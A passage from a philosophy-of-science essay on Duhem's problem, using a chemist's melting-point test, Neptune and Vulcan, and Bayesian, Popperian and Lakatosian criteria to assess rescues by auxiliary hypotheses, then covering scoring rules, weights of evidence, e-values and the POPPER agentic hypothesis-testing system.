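This ratio doesn't depend on the unknown theories, but it shows only which of the two is more probable, and both may be false. Sober's likelihood comparisons have the same limitation.

Mayo tries to avoid the catchall by testing narrow claims about particular errors. This works well for a thermometer, because a chemist can list its likely faults and imitate them. It is harder to see how it works for a broad theory, because a test of Newton's theory is severe only if the theory would probably have failed it if false, and that again depends on what else might be true.

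Larry Laudan, in *How about bust?*, agrees with Mayo that the Bayesian treatment fails and thinks hers is moving in the right direction, but he warns that she may be solving a different problem. According to Mayo, he wants her to consider how well whole theories explain things and solve problems. She replies that philosophers turned to comparing whole theories because they gave up on Duhem's original question too soon. Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, argues that nobody has a well-developed solution.

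How much the unlisted rivals matter depends on the case. Suppose the chemist thinks that, if the powder is not X, there is a 10% chance that it is something she has not considered. She gives F a probability of 0.775 for the other compounds she has considered, but does not know its probability for the rest. P(F | not-T) must then lie between about 0.70 and 0.80, and the final probability of T is between 0.13 and 0.14. For a fundamental theory of gravity, the unlisted rivals might account for most of the probability of not-T, and the range would be too wide to be useful.

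### Estimating the likelihoods from controls

The chemist can begin by listing what the prediction depends on. The list should include the auxiliaries already mentioned and the assumption that the heating is slow enough for the thermometer to keep up. She should test an auxiliary separately if she doubts it and the prediction would be much more likely to fail if it were false. Checking the melting point in a second handbook takes a minute.

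She can then estimate the two likelihoods by running the whole procedure on samples she has already identified. Positive controls are samples that she knows to be X, and negative controls are samples that she knows to be something else. Suppose she tests 40 of each, taking a thermometer at random from the laboratory's stock each time. The test fails for 2 of the positive controls and 31 of the negative ones:

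P(F | T) ≈ 2/40 = 0.05

P(F | not-T) ≈ 31/40 = 0.775

These numbers nearly match her earlier estimates, so the probability of T again falls from 0.70 to 0.13. This time, however, she did not have to guess how a broken thermometer behaves.

She should not multiply by P(A) again, because the control runs already include some bad thermometers. If she has checked her own thermometer against the reference compound, she should compare it only with control runs whose thermometers passed the same check. If she uses one thermometer for all 80 runs, she learns only about that thermometer, not the stock.

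Forty runs leave considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is 0.006 to 0.17 for P(F | T) and 0.62 to 0.89 for P(F | not-T). If she varies P(F | T) over its interval and keeps P(F | not-T) at 0.775, the final probability of T ranges from 0.02 to 0.34. It ranges only from 0.12 to 0.16 if she varies P(F | not-T) and keeps P(F | T) at 0.05, so she would gain more from extra positive controls than from extra negative ones.

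Now suppose that none of the 40 positive controls had failed. Sober's tuberculosis companies estimate each error rate by the observed frequency, which would here be 0/40. If she put this zero into Bayes' theorem, a failure would refute T. But a test that fails 7% of the time with real X still has about a 5% chance of passing 40 times in a row. The upper 95% confidence limit p is the solution of

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05

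which is 0.072. At that rate, and with P(F | not-T) still at 0.775, a failure would leave T at 0.18. Even 3,000 positive controls without a failure would only lower the limit to about 0.1%. Controls can show that a failure is rare when T is true, but no finite number of them can show that it is impossible.

If she needs a single figure, she can use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one failure and one pass to the observed counts. The rule follows from treating every failure rate as equally probable beforehand. It gives 1/42, or 0.024, for 0 failures in 40, and 32/42, or 0.76, for 31 in 40. With these figures, a failed test leaves the probability of T at about 0.07.

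### Whether the controls resemble the real case

Controls give the right error rates only if the test works the same way on the unknown sample as on the controls. Galileo checked his telescope by reading flags on ships and inscriptions on distant buildings before observing Jupiter. Sober notes that people at the time could reasonably wonder whether results at such short distances also held for the sky.

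Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, argues that an auxiliary should be reliable for the job at hand and need not be true. His example is the formula that scientists used to measure gravity with a pendulum:

a = 4π² l / T²

Here l is the pendulum's length and, in this formula only, T is the time of a full swing. The formula is strictly false because it ignores how wide the swing is. A pendulum that swings 30° to each side takes about 1.7% longer than the formula implies, but at 5° the difference is only about 0.05%, so an experimenter who keeps the swings small can rely on the formula. Similarly, the chemist needs her thermometer to be accurate near 80 °C but not in ice water, so she should choose a reference compound that melts near 80 °C.

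If she takes the positive controls from fresh bottles of X, but the unknown powder came from an unlabeled jar, the controls won't show how often damp or impurities make the test fail. The true P(F | T) is then higher than 0.05, so she will lower the probability of T too far. She could store some known X in similar jars and test that as well.

The negative controls may be too easy to distinguish from X. Suppose she took them from a shelf of miscellaneous compounds, but thinks that a powder that is not X has an even chance of being a close relative of X that also melts near 80 °C. If these relatives fail the test only 20% of the time, P(F | not-T) is 0.5 × 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 0.49. The probability of T after the failed test is then 0.19 instead of 0.13.

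## Judging a rescue by a new auxiliary

A chemist whose test has failed can still believe that her powder is X (T) if she replaces the auxiliary. Instead of assuming that her thermometer is sound (A), she might assume that it reads six degrees low (A′). This rescues T, because T and A′ together no longer imply the observation that failed to occur. Critics call A′ ad hoc if someone introduced it only to cope with the failure, and they worry that anyone willing to do this can keep any theory forever. But a celebrated discovery in astronomy began as a rescue of this kind.

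### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. The auxiliary was the accepted list of planets, on which Uranus was the outermost. John Couch Adams, who would later correct Laplace's calculation for the moon, and Urbain Le Verrier independently worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle looked for the planet and found Neptune.

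Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun slowly moves around the sun, about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory can explain with the known planets. Le Verrier postulated another planet, Vulcan, to account for the excess. Gershman's *How to never be wrong* recounts that many astronomers reported seeing Vulcan and that Le Verrier died convinced it existed. General relativity then explained the excess precisely without an extra planet.

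The same astronomer defended the same theory both times, and was right once and wrong once. The two cases are therefore a hard test for any rule meant to separate good rescues from bad ones.

### Testability and new predictions

Karl Popper admitted that logic cannot stop people from saving a theory. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he lists four ways of doing it: adding an ad hoc hypothesis, changing the definitions, doubting the experimenter and doubting the theoretician. He therefore proposes a rule that a new auxiliary is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system prohibits more than before.

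If the chemist's thermometer reads six degrees low, it will read low with other compounds too, and she can check that. If she says only that something unknown disturbed this one measurement, she has added nothing testable. Popper tolerates that excuse when nobody can repeat the observation, but the chemist can repeat her measurement.

Popper's example of a bad auxiliary is the hypothesis, proposed by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz, that objects shorten as they move through the ether, the medium in which light was assumed to travel. The shortening would be just enough to explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, and Popper conceded it in a later footnote, but he still considered the hypothesis less testable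 than special relativity, so he now treated being ad hoc as a matter of degree.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach point out that the hypothesis that Neptune existed was also ad hoc, and that observation vindicated it. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, objects that they misdescribe Popper, whose rule concerns testability. The objection seems fair, since astronomers could test Adams and Le Verrier's hypothesis by looking where it placed the planet. Mayer (2012), on the website Why Evolution Is True, adds that Galle's observation did not depend on Newton's laws being true. Someone who doubted those laws could still accept that Galle had seen a planet.

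But Vulcan was testable as well. Imre Lakatos called the auxiliaries around a research programme's core its protective belt. Under his criterion, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, a change to the belt is degenerating if it only removes a conflict with the evidence, and progressive if it also leads to a novel prediction.

Lakatos first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody had observed the phenomenon before. He and Elie Zahar later included known phenomena that the new hypothesis was not designed to explain. On either definition, the sighting of Neptune counts in favor of the Neptune hypothesis, but the irregularities of Uranus do not. On the later definition, Mercury's orbit can also count in favor of general relativity if Einstein did not design the theory to fit it.

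The prediction that Vulcan would appear was novel too. Lakatos's criterion can distinguish Neptune from Vulcan only if it requires the prediction to succeed, and nobody can know whether it will when the rescue is first proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that Lakatos gave no way to measure degeneration and no point at which it becomes fatal, and raises the question of why novel predictions are valuable.

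### Comparing probabilities

Howson and Urbach judge a rescue by the probability of the new auxiliary, A′, given the evidence. This is sensible because the theory T and A′ together can never be more probable than A′ alone, so if A′ remains incredible, the rescued combination does too.

Strevens complains that this kind of answer mostly redescribes the problem. If a good rescue is one that leaves T and A′ probable, we still want to know when that happens. He instead compares the probabilities of T and A before the failure. He calls a rescue "glorious" if T was much more probable than A, and "desperate" if T was much less probable. He gets this from the partial posterior, the probability T would have if we learned only that T and A are not both true.

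Take Newton's theory with illustrative priors of 0.99 for T and 0.7 for A, and assume that the two are independent. The probability that they are not both true is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7, or 0.307. Then

Q(T) = 0.99 × 0.3 / 0.307 = 0.97

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.01 / 0.307 = 0.02

So T barely falls, and A, the claim that the list of planets is complete, almost certainly has to go.

For a desperate case, Strevens borrows an example from Howson and Urbach. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed in *Worlds in Collision* that giant comets had passed close to the earth in historical times and caused events such as the parting of the Red Sea. Upheavals like that should have left clear records all over the world. Velikovsky explained their absence by saying that humanity had collectively repressed the memory. Let T be his theory of the comets, and let A say that no such amnesia occurred. Even with a generous prior of 0.4 for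 T, and 0.95 for A,

Q(T) = 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.62 = 0.03

Q(A) = 0.95 × 0.6 / 0.62 = 0.92

This time T collapses and A survives, so replacing A does not help.

Strevens's comparison settles the question he accuses others of leaving open, but it doesn't depend on what A′ is. By this comparison, blaming the list of planets is equally reasonable whether the replacement adds a planet or an invisible demon. The comparison also doesn't distinguish Neptune from Vulcan. Newton's theory was, if anything, more secure after Neptune was discovered, so by the same comparison it would have been reasonable to blame the list of planets again.

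| Test | Neptune | Vulcan |
|---|---|---|
| Popper: is the system more testable? | Yes | Yes |
| Lakatos: does it predict something new? | Yes, and Galle found it | Yes, but it was never confirmed |
| Howson and Urbach: is A′ probable given the evidence? | Yes, even more so after the sighting | For Le Verrier, yes; after Einstein, no |
| Strevens: was T much more probable than A? | Yes | Yes |

This is less of a defect than it looks. Le Verrier had good reason to look for Vulcan, and the mistake was to remain convinced that it existed. Suppose that after the discrepancy an astronomer assigns a probability of 0.77 to Newton's theory with Vulcan, 0.20 to Newton's theory with some other unseen cause, and 0.03 to Newton's theory being false. Suppose also that each search has a 50% chance of missing Vulcan if it exists. After five independent, unsuccessful searches, the probability of Vulcan falls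 to about 0.09, while that of Newton's theory is still 0.88.

Failed searches for Vulcan could not by themselves greatly lower the probability of Newton's theory, because some other unseen cause might still explain the orbit. The large drop came from a rival theory that implied the observed figure without a new auxiliary.

### What a tailored auxiliary costs

People can easily invent an auxiliary that fits a failed prediction perfectly. Gershman says that in a Bayesian analysis "ad hoc" is only a label for a hypothesis with a low prior and a high likelihood. A high likelihood usually comes with a low prior here, because an auxiliary specific enough to imply the exact result is one of many that people could have proposed.

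Suppose the chemist's powder appears to melt at 74 °C. If the powder is X, a thermometer that reads exactly six degrees low fully explains the reading. She assigns a probability of 0.1 to the thermometer being faulty and divides this equally among twenty possible errors, from ten degrees low to ten degrees high. The prior of A′ is therefore only 0.005.

If the powder is not X, she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that it is compound Y, which really does melt at 74. The other candidates melt so far from 74 that none of these errors could produce the reading. The two surviving possibilities are:

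X, with a thermometer reading six degrees low: 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035

Y, with a sound thermometer: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027

The probability of T falls from 0.70 to 0.0035 / 0.0305, or 0.11. The probability of A′ rises from 0.005 to 0.11, a factor of 23, but A′ is still improbable.

She has to use the prior probability of the particular fault that fits the reading. If she instead used 0.1, the prior probability that the thermometer is faulty at all, while still assuming the exact fit of this particular fault, she would replace 0.0035 with 0.07 and wrongly leave T at 0.72.

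The Neptune hypothesis was also tailored to the evidence. Adams and Le Verrier needed a planet on a particular orbit, which nobody would have thought likely beforehand. But no rival theory predicted the irregularities in Uranus's motion any better, so Newton's theory lost little probability by needing such a specific assumption. Once astronomers gave up the old list of planets, most of that list's probability went to the few replacements that could explain the irregularities. A hypothesis with a tiny prior could therefore become nearly certain, and John Herschel already spoke of the planet with great confidence based on the calculations.

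This also helps to explain the value of novel predictions. Schindler's *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* discusses the view that successful predictions should count for more than known evidence. One rationale is that they guard against ad hoc hypotheses. A new reading tests an auxiliary that was made to fit an earlier one. If the chemist tries a reference compound that melts at 80 and the thermometer again reads 74, she rules out Y with a sound thermometer. Only X with the faulty thermometer is left, so her rescue has succeeded.

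### Why repeated rescues add up

A theory may remain probable after one rescue but not after five. If A has probability 0.7, each refutation by itself multiplies the odds of T by 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. If Newton's theory had started at 0.99 and suffered five such refutations, each involving a different, independent auxiliary, its probability would have fallen to 0.97, then 0.90, 0.73, 0.45 and 0.19.

The number of failed predictions matters less than the number of new assumptions needed to explain them. One unknown planet can explain a hundred odd positions of Uranus, and the improbability of that planet counts against the explanation only once. If every odd position needed its own planet, the explanation would be extremely improbable.

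Conspiracy theories tend to have this problem. Gershman gives the example of Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say that the Jews emigrated, they have to explain why the immigration statistics disagree, and if they say that the statistics are false, they have to explain why someone falsified them. If each step had a probability of 0.1 given the theory and the earlier steps, all three together would have a probability of 0.001 given the theory.

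Believers may reply that the later steps are not improbable, since a conspiracy powerful enough to take the first step could easily take the rest. But then they have assumed a much more powerful conspiracy, and that assumption is improbable instead.

### When resistance is rational

On Gershman's account, people who resist contrary evidence can be reasoning well if they have a strong prior belief in T and are ready to adopt auxiliaries that make the awkward observation probable. He states the second condition as a "consistency assumption":

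P(F | T and not-A) = 1

In other words, if T is true and the old auxiliary is false, F was bound to happen. He derives this from two further assumptions. Sparsity means that only a few auxiliaries have much probability, and determinism means that each auxiliary either makes the observation nearly certain or nearly rules it out.

The weak step in the derivation is its use of beliefs formed after the observation. Gershman argues that a person with sparse beliefs will then discard the auxiliaries that conflict with the observation, and that the remaining ones make it certain. But P(F | T and not-A) is supposed to measure how well T predicted F beforehand. If the chemist considers twenty faults equally probable and only one would give a reading of 74, that probability is 0.05, however confident she later becomes about which fault it was. Sparsity doesn't make the first reading less surprising,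 though it gives her a reason to expect the same fault next time.

His conclusion can still hold, because T's final probability depends on how T compares with its rivals. If they also gave the reading a probability of only 0.05, the partial posterior would still be correct. It would overstate T's probability if some rival gave the reading a high probability, as Y does.

The psychological evidence for the two assumptions is mixed. For sparsity, Gershman cites an experiment by Amy Perfors and Daniel Navarro, who asked people to invent concepts that apply to numbers from 1 to 1,000. In 83% of cases the concept covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. This suggests people like narrow hypotheses, which is not quite the same as considering only a few. For determinism, he cites Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville, who showed four-year-olds a cause that worked only some of the time. The children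 inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Gershman also notes a study that found evidence that people prefer near-determinism but found no support for sparsity.

Gershman, Hayley Dorfman and others ran a more direct test. Participants chose between two mines that yielded either gold or rocks. In one condition, the experimenters told them that a tycoon sometimes replaced a mine's contents with gold. In another, they told them that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks. They never told participants when this happened. Rocks are stronger evidence about a mine with the tycoon than with the bandit, because the tycoon never leaves rocks. Participants learned more from bad outcomes with the tycoon, as the Bayesian account predicts, although they also showed a general bias toward optimism.

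This shows that beliefs about auxiliaries affect how people learn, but it doesn't show that stubborn people are rational. Gershman acknowledges that motivated reasoning can explain many of the same findings, and that no systematic study has yet measured people's hypotheses, priors and likelihoods separately.

### Can a confident believer save anything?

If a high prior protects Newton's theory, it ought to protect Velikovsky's too. Someone who assigned prior probabilities of 0.99 to the comets and 0.7 to the absence of amnesia would end up with 0.97 for the comets, just as the astronomers did for Newton's theory. Strevens accepts that Velikovsky may have been rational by his own standards.

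The objection is correct for a single failure but much weaker for a series, because each refutation multiplies the odds of T by the same factor however high they are. A believer who starts at a million to one in favor of T will drop below even odds after twelve independent failures if each auxiliary has a probability of 0.7. If each has a probability of 0.99, three failures bring the odds down to even.

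The believer can slow this down by trusting the auxiliaries less from the beginning. But the same lower trust must apply whether a test fails or succeeds, so T also gets less support from a success. If the chemist had put the probability of a sound thermometer at 0.05, her original failure would have lowered T only from 0.70 to 0.68, and a pass would have raised it only to 0.72.

If she abandons A, she also has to reconsider any earlier evidence that depended on it. Strevens points out that scientists have often used the same auxiliary in earlier tests of the theory, so if it is false, those tests lose much of their value. Suppose the thermometer had shown the powder melting at 80 on Monday, which raised the probability of T to 0.91, and showed no melting on Tuesday. If she decides that the thermometer was broken on both days, she loses Monday's evidence as well and has to go back to 0.70.

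None of this rules out an absurdly high prior, and neither does Bayes' theorem alone, but critics can ask where the 0.99 came from. Velikovsky's theory of the comets lacked the long record of successful predictions that had given Newton's theory its standing.

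## Turning failures into a score and combining several

An evaluator can combine the results of several tests of the same theory using a veto, a fixed penalty or a logarithmic score. A veto means rejecting the theory as soon as one requirement fails. A fixed penalty subtracts the same number of points for every failure. A logarithmic score adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so a failure lowers the score more when it is much more probable if the theory is false than if it is true.

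If the logarithms have base 2, the unit is the bit. Adding one bit doubles the odds, and subtracting one halves them. The chemist's failed melting test scores log₂(0.05/0.77), or −3.94 bits. A pass would have scored log₂(0.95/0.23), or +2.05 bits. Her prior odds of 7/3 correspond to 1.22 bits, so the failure lowers them to −2.72 bits, which corresponds to the probability of 0.13 found earlier.

The statistician I. J. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. He recounts in *Weight of Evidence* that he and Alan Turing used it during the Second World War to break the German naval Enigma cipher. Turing measured it in bans (base 10) and decibans. A deciban is about the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice. The chemist's failure has a weight of about −12 decibans.

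The table compares the three scores for failures from earlier examples, with a fixed penalty of one point.

| Failure | Likelihood ratio | Veto | Fixed penalty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder does not melt at 80 °C | 0.065 | Reject | −1 | −3.94 bits |
| The same, but 99% of the other compounds melt at 80 °C | 0.85 | Reject | −1 | −0.24 bits |
| Negative tuberculosis test | 0.003 | Reject | −1 | −8.38 bits |
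| Powder seems to melt at 78 °C | 4 | Reject | −1 | +2.00 bits |

A veto amounts to a score of minus infinity, which is correct only for a refutation. The fixed penalty treats the four failures as equally serious, even though one is evidence for the theory, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate a likelihood. If controls show that all the tests on a checklist have similar likelihood ratios, counting failures and passes gives nearly the same ranking as the logarithmic score.

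### Scoring a reported probability

Suppose the chemist reports her probability for T to a supervisor, who will later find out what the powder is and score the report. The supervisor should choose a scoring rule that gives the chemist no reason to misreport her opinion. Statisticians call such a rule proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes q minimizes her expected penalty by reporting q. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

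Let p be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if T is true and 0 if it is false. Two strictly proper rules are

Brier penalty = (p − y)²

logarithmic penalty = −log₂(probability reported for what turned out to be true)

With the Brier rule, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on her report, so a dishonest report adds (p − q)² to her expected penalty. If q is 0.13 and she reports zero, the addition is 0.13², or about 0.017. Under the logarithmic rule, the same report makes her expected penalty infinite, because there is a 13% chance that the powder is X, which she reported as impossible.

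The chemist does best to report 0.13 under either rule, but the rules differ greatly in how much they discourage a false claim of refutation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, allow an infinite penalty only when an event occurs that the forecaster gave a probability of zero. A chemist who follows Cromwell's rule therefore never risks an infinite penalty.

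The choice of scoring rule also affects how forecasters compare. Suppose that after failures like this one, laboratory V always reports zero and laboratory W always reports 0.4, while the correct probability is 0.13. V's average excess is 0.017 on the Brier rule and W's is 0.073, so V looks better. On the logarithmic rule, W's excess is 0.26 bits and V's is infinite, so W looks better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice should depend on which errors matter.

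A reasonable-looking scoring rule can reward a veto. If the supervisor scores the chemist by the absolute difference between p and y, the chemist's expected penalty is 0.23 for reporting her actual probability of 0.13 and 0.13 for reporting zero, so she would do better by pretending that the failure had refuted T.

The weight of evidence is the difference between the logarithmic penalties for T and not-T. The failure had a probability of 0.05 under T, a penalty of 4.32 bits, and 0.77 under not-T, a penalty of 0.38 bits. T therefore loses 3.94 bits. Adding up weights of evidence compares how well T and not-T predicted the results.

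### Deciding whether to rely on the claim

Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, insists that a weight of evidence should depend on probabilities and not on utilities, meaning how good or bad the consequences would be. The consequences matter when somebody has to act. Suppose a colleague wants to use the powder as X. Relying on the claim gains 1 if it is true and costs 20 if it is false. With a probability p for T, the expected gain is positive if

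p × 1 − (1 − p) × 20 > 0

which requires p to be above 20/21, or 0.952. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false claim divided by the sum of that cost and the gain from a true one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same formula to exam instructions for language models. A model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A penalty of 20 corresponds to the chemist's 0.952. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, the figure used in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026).)

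After the failed melting test, relying on the label has an expected value of about −17, so the colleague should not use the powder. This would be the right decision even for someone who had been much more confident in T before the test. The failure divides the odds on T by 15.4, and using the powder requires odds above 20 afterwards, so the odds before the test would have to exceed 308, a probability of about 0.997. A laboratory that starts with a lower probability can adopt the policy "one failed melting test and we don't use the powder" and always make the right decision by its own standards, although T has not been refuted.

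The policy should go in the laboratory's instructions, though, and should not change the chemist's probabilities. If she records "do not use, 0.13" and later finds that the thermometer was cracked, she can return to 0.70. The policy also depends on the stakes. If using the powder gained 20 when the claim was true and lost only 1 when it was false, the threshold would be 0.048, and the colleague should use the powder despite the failure.

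With the original stakes, the colleague should not rely on the claim after a pass either, since a pass raises the probability of T only to 0.91. A fifth of the other compounds also melt at 80 °C, so even repeated passes cannot raise it above 0.70/(0.70 + 0.06), or 0.92. That is still too low, so the chemist needs a different kind of test.

### Two failures, one thermometer or two

Weights of evidence add up correctly only if each is conditional on the evidence already counted. Good writes this as

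W(T : F₁ and F₂) = W(T : F₁) + W(T : F₂ given F₁)

Using the same evidence twice then doesn't change the total, because its second weight is zero. People make a mistake when they add the two separate weights without checking whether the first result has changed the probability of the second.

Suppose the chemist tests the same powder with two thermometers that are sound or broken independently of each other, and both tests fail. If the powder is X, the failures are independent:

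P(F₁ and F₂ | T) = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If it is not X, there is a 0.8 chance that it is a compound that does not melt at 80 °C. Each test then fails with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. There is a 0.2 chance that it does melt at 80 °C, and each test then fails with probability 0.05. So

P(F₁ and F₂ | not-T) = 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.7225

The odds of T fall from 7/3 to 7/3 × 0.0025/0.7225, and its probability from 0.70 to 0.008.

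Adding −3.94 bits twice would have given a probability of 0.010, which is slightly wrong because both tests used the same powder. The first failure is evidence that the powder, if it is not X, is one of the compounds that do not melt at 80 °C. The probability of a second failure if the powder is not X therefore rises from 0.77 to 0.94, so the second failure contributes −4.23 bits.

The error is far larger if she uses the same thermometer twice and a broken one always repeats its reading. If the powder is X, both tests fail exactly when the thermometer is broken and its repeated reading is a failure. If the powder is something else, a sound thermometer also gives the same result both times. So

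P(F₁ and F₂ | T) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

P(F₁ and F₂ | not-T) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

These are the same likelihoods as for a single failure, so the probability of T stays at 0.13. Given the earlier failures, a third or a hundredth has a probability of 1 whether or not T is true, so its weight is zero. If she simply added up the scores for ten failures, they would count 39 bits against T and leave its probability at about three in a trillion.

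To avoid this, she can work out the likelihood of the whole set of results for each state s of the shared auxiliary, and then average:

P(F₁ and … and Fₙ | T) = sum over s of P(s | T) × P(F₁ | T and s) × … × P(Fₙ | T and s)

This is valid if the tests are independent once the state is known. She does the same for not-T, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. She can simply add the scores of results that share no auxiliary or other unknown.

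Changing the thermometer removes only one of the auxiliaries the tests share. Suppose that, if the powder is X, there is a 2% chance that damp has spoiled it so that it no longer melts at 80 °C. After two failures on independent thermometers, the probability of T is 0.06. As she adds thermometers, the likelihood ratio approaches 0.02/0.8, so the probability of T never falls below 0.055.

### When repeating the same test is better

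The effect of repeated failures on the probability of T depends on how a broken instrument behaves. If a broken thermometer gives a fresh random reading each time, two failed tests with the same thermometer leave T with a probability of 0.07, and enough further failures bring that probability arbitrarily close to zero.

Bovens and Hartmann modelled unreliable instruments in this way, as giving random results. In part of their model, repeated results from one instrument support a hypothesis more than results from independent instruments, other things being equal. This was surprising because philosophers had generally assumed that independent instruments give more support.

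The chemist's case shows why. Suppose she has little trust in her laboratory's thermometers, so P(A) is 0.2, and a broken one, reading at random, produces a failure one time in ten. After two failures on the same thermometer, the probability of T is 0.10, but after one failure on each of two independent thermometers, it is 0.19. A broken thermometer would rarely fail twice, so the repeated result is good evidence that this thermometer is sound, which makes both readings more credible. With two thermometers, she has only one reading from which to judge whether each is sound.

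*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) replaces random instruments with systematically biased ones. Independent sources then regain their advantage, although more independence still does not always help. With the figures just given, two failures on one thermometer that always repeats its first reading leave the probability of T at 0.44, so they are much weaker evidence than two independent failures. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument conveys no information. Real faults are often milder, like that of the thermometer that reads two degrees low.

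### E-values

All these calculations use P(F | not-T), which people may dispute. E-values can limit how often a score misleads even if this probability is wrong. *E-values* (2019) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because, if the hypothesis is true, the probability of an e-value of c or more is at most 1/c.

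For T, the chemist can use the likelihood ratio turned upside down. A failure has an e-value of 0.77/0.05, or 15.4, and a pass has one of 0.23/0.95, or 0.24. If the powder is X, the expected value is

0.05 × 15.4 + 0.95 × 0.24 = 0.77 + 0.23 = 1

Turing had noticed this too, and Good reports his theorem that the expected factor in favor of a wrong hypothesis is 1. The 0.77 cancels out in the sum, so the limit holds even if she has badly misjudged the other compounds. Similarly, a gambler who bets a dollar against T at fair odds has at most a one in ten chance of ending up with ten dollars if T is true.

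The limit depends on P(A). *Optimal testing using combined test statistics across independent studies* (2023) requires the expected value to be at most 1 for every distribution that the tested hypothesis allows. If the chemist refuses to assign a probability to the thermometer being broken, she has to allow for the case in which it is certainly broken. A failure then happens half the time, and the expected value becomes 7.8. The highest e-value she could safely give a failure is 2, so a failure would be only weak evidence against T.

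If the tests are independent when the hypothesis is true, she can multiply their e-values. Two failures on independent thermometers give 15.4 × 15.4, or 237. If she knows nothing about how the tests depend on each other, she can average the e-values instead. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) explains that, in this case, essentially no other method that treats the tests alike does better. Two failures on the same thermometer average 15.4, the same as one failure, which is right if the second reading just repeats the first.

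### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values in POPPER, a system in which language models design and run tests of a hypothesis written in ordinary language. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. POPPER tries to reject the null hypothesis of no such relationship.

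A design agent proposes something measurable that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70's activity does not correlate with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues. Another language model checks whether the proposal is relevant. An execution agent then analyzes the data and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the proposed statement is true. POPPER converts it into an e-value with

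e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1

The figures in the ZAP70 example fit κ = 0.5. The first test had a p-value of 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gives an e-value of 5.3 and a running product of 2.67. The third test did not produce a p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78, which matches the formula only if the third test also halved the product. With an error limit α of 0.1, POPPER stops and declares the hypothesis validated once the product reaches 1/α, or 10.

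Huang and colleagues prove that if the null hypothesis is true, POPPER validates a hypothesis with probability at most α. The proof assumes that the null hypothesis implies every statement tested, that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the data already used, and that the decision to stop depends only on those data. To satisfy the second assumption, POPPER shows the design agent only descriptions of the datasets.

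Duhem's problem arises again in the assumption about implication. Even if ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2, the two genes could correlate because both are active in the same immune cells and some tissues contain more of these cells than others. The null hypothesis implies no correlation only if there is no such common cause. If this auxiliary assumption is false, a large dataset can make a wrong validation almost certain, whatever α is.

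Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a set of 86 hypotheses from six fields, and on two sets about genes that affect interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They made false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data. POPPER's power is the share of true hypotheses it validated.

| Result, with α = 0.1 | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
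| Error rate without the relevance check | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Error rate with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| Power, POPPER | 0.638 | 0.580 | 0.591 |

POPPER's error rate of 0.103 is slightly above the limit, contrary to the text's claim that the rate stayed below it everywhere, but the excess is well within the variation between runs. The relevance check clearly matters, though it was somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%. Among 128 failed runs, the most common problem was a misread p-value (36%), and in 17% the test did not follow from the hypothesis.

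Shuffling is a rather easy negative control. It should destroy all correlations, including those due to a common cause, so the error rates do not show how often POPPER would mistake such a correlation for regulation. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) highlights a related false positive that Huang and colleagues reported themselves, in which an agent took a genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence of regulation. It also notes that POPPER has so far used only existing databases and performed no physical experiments.

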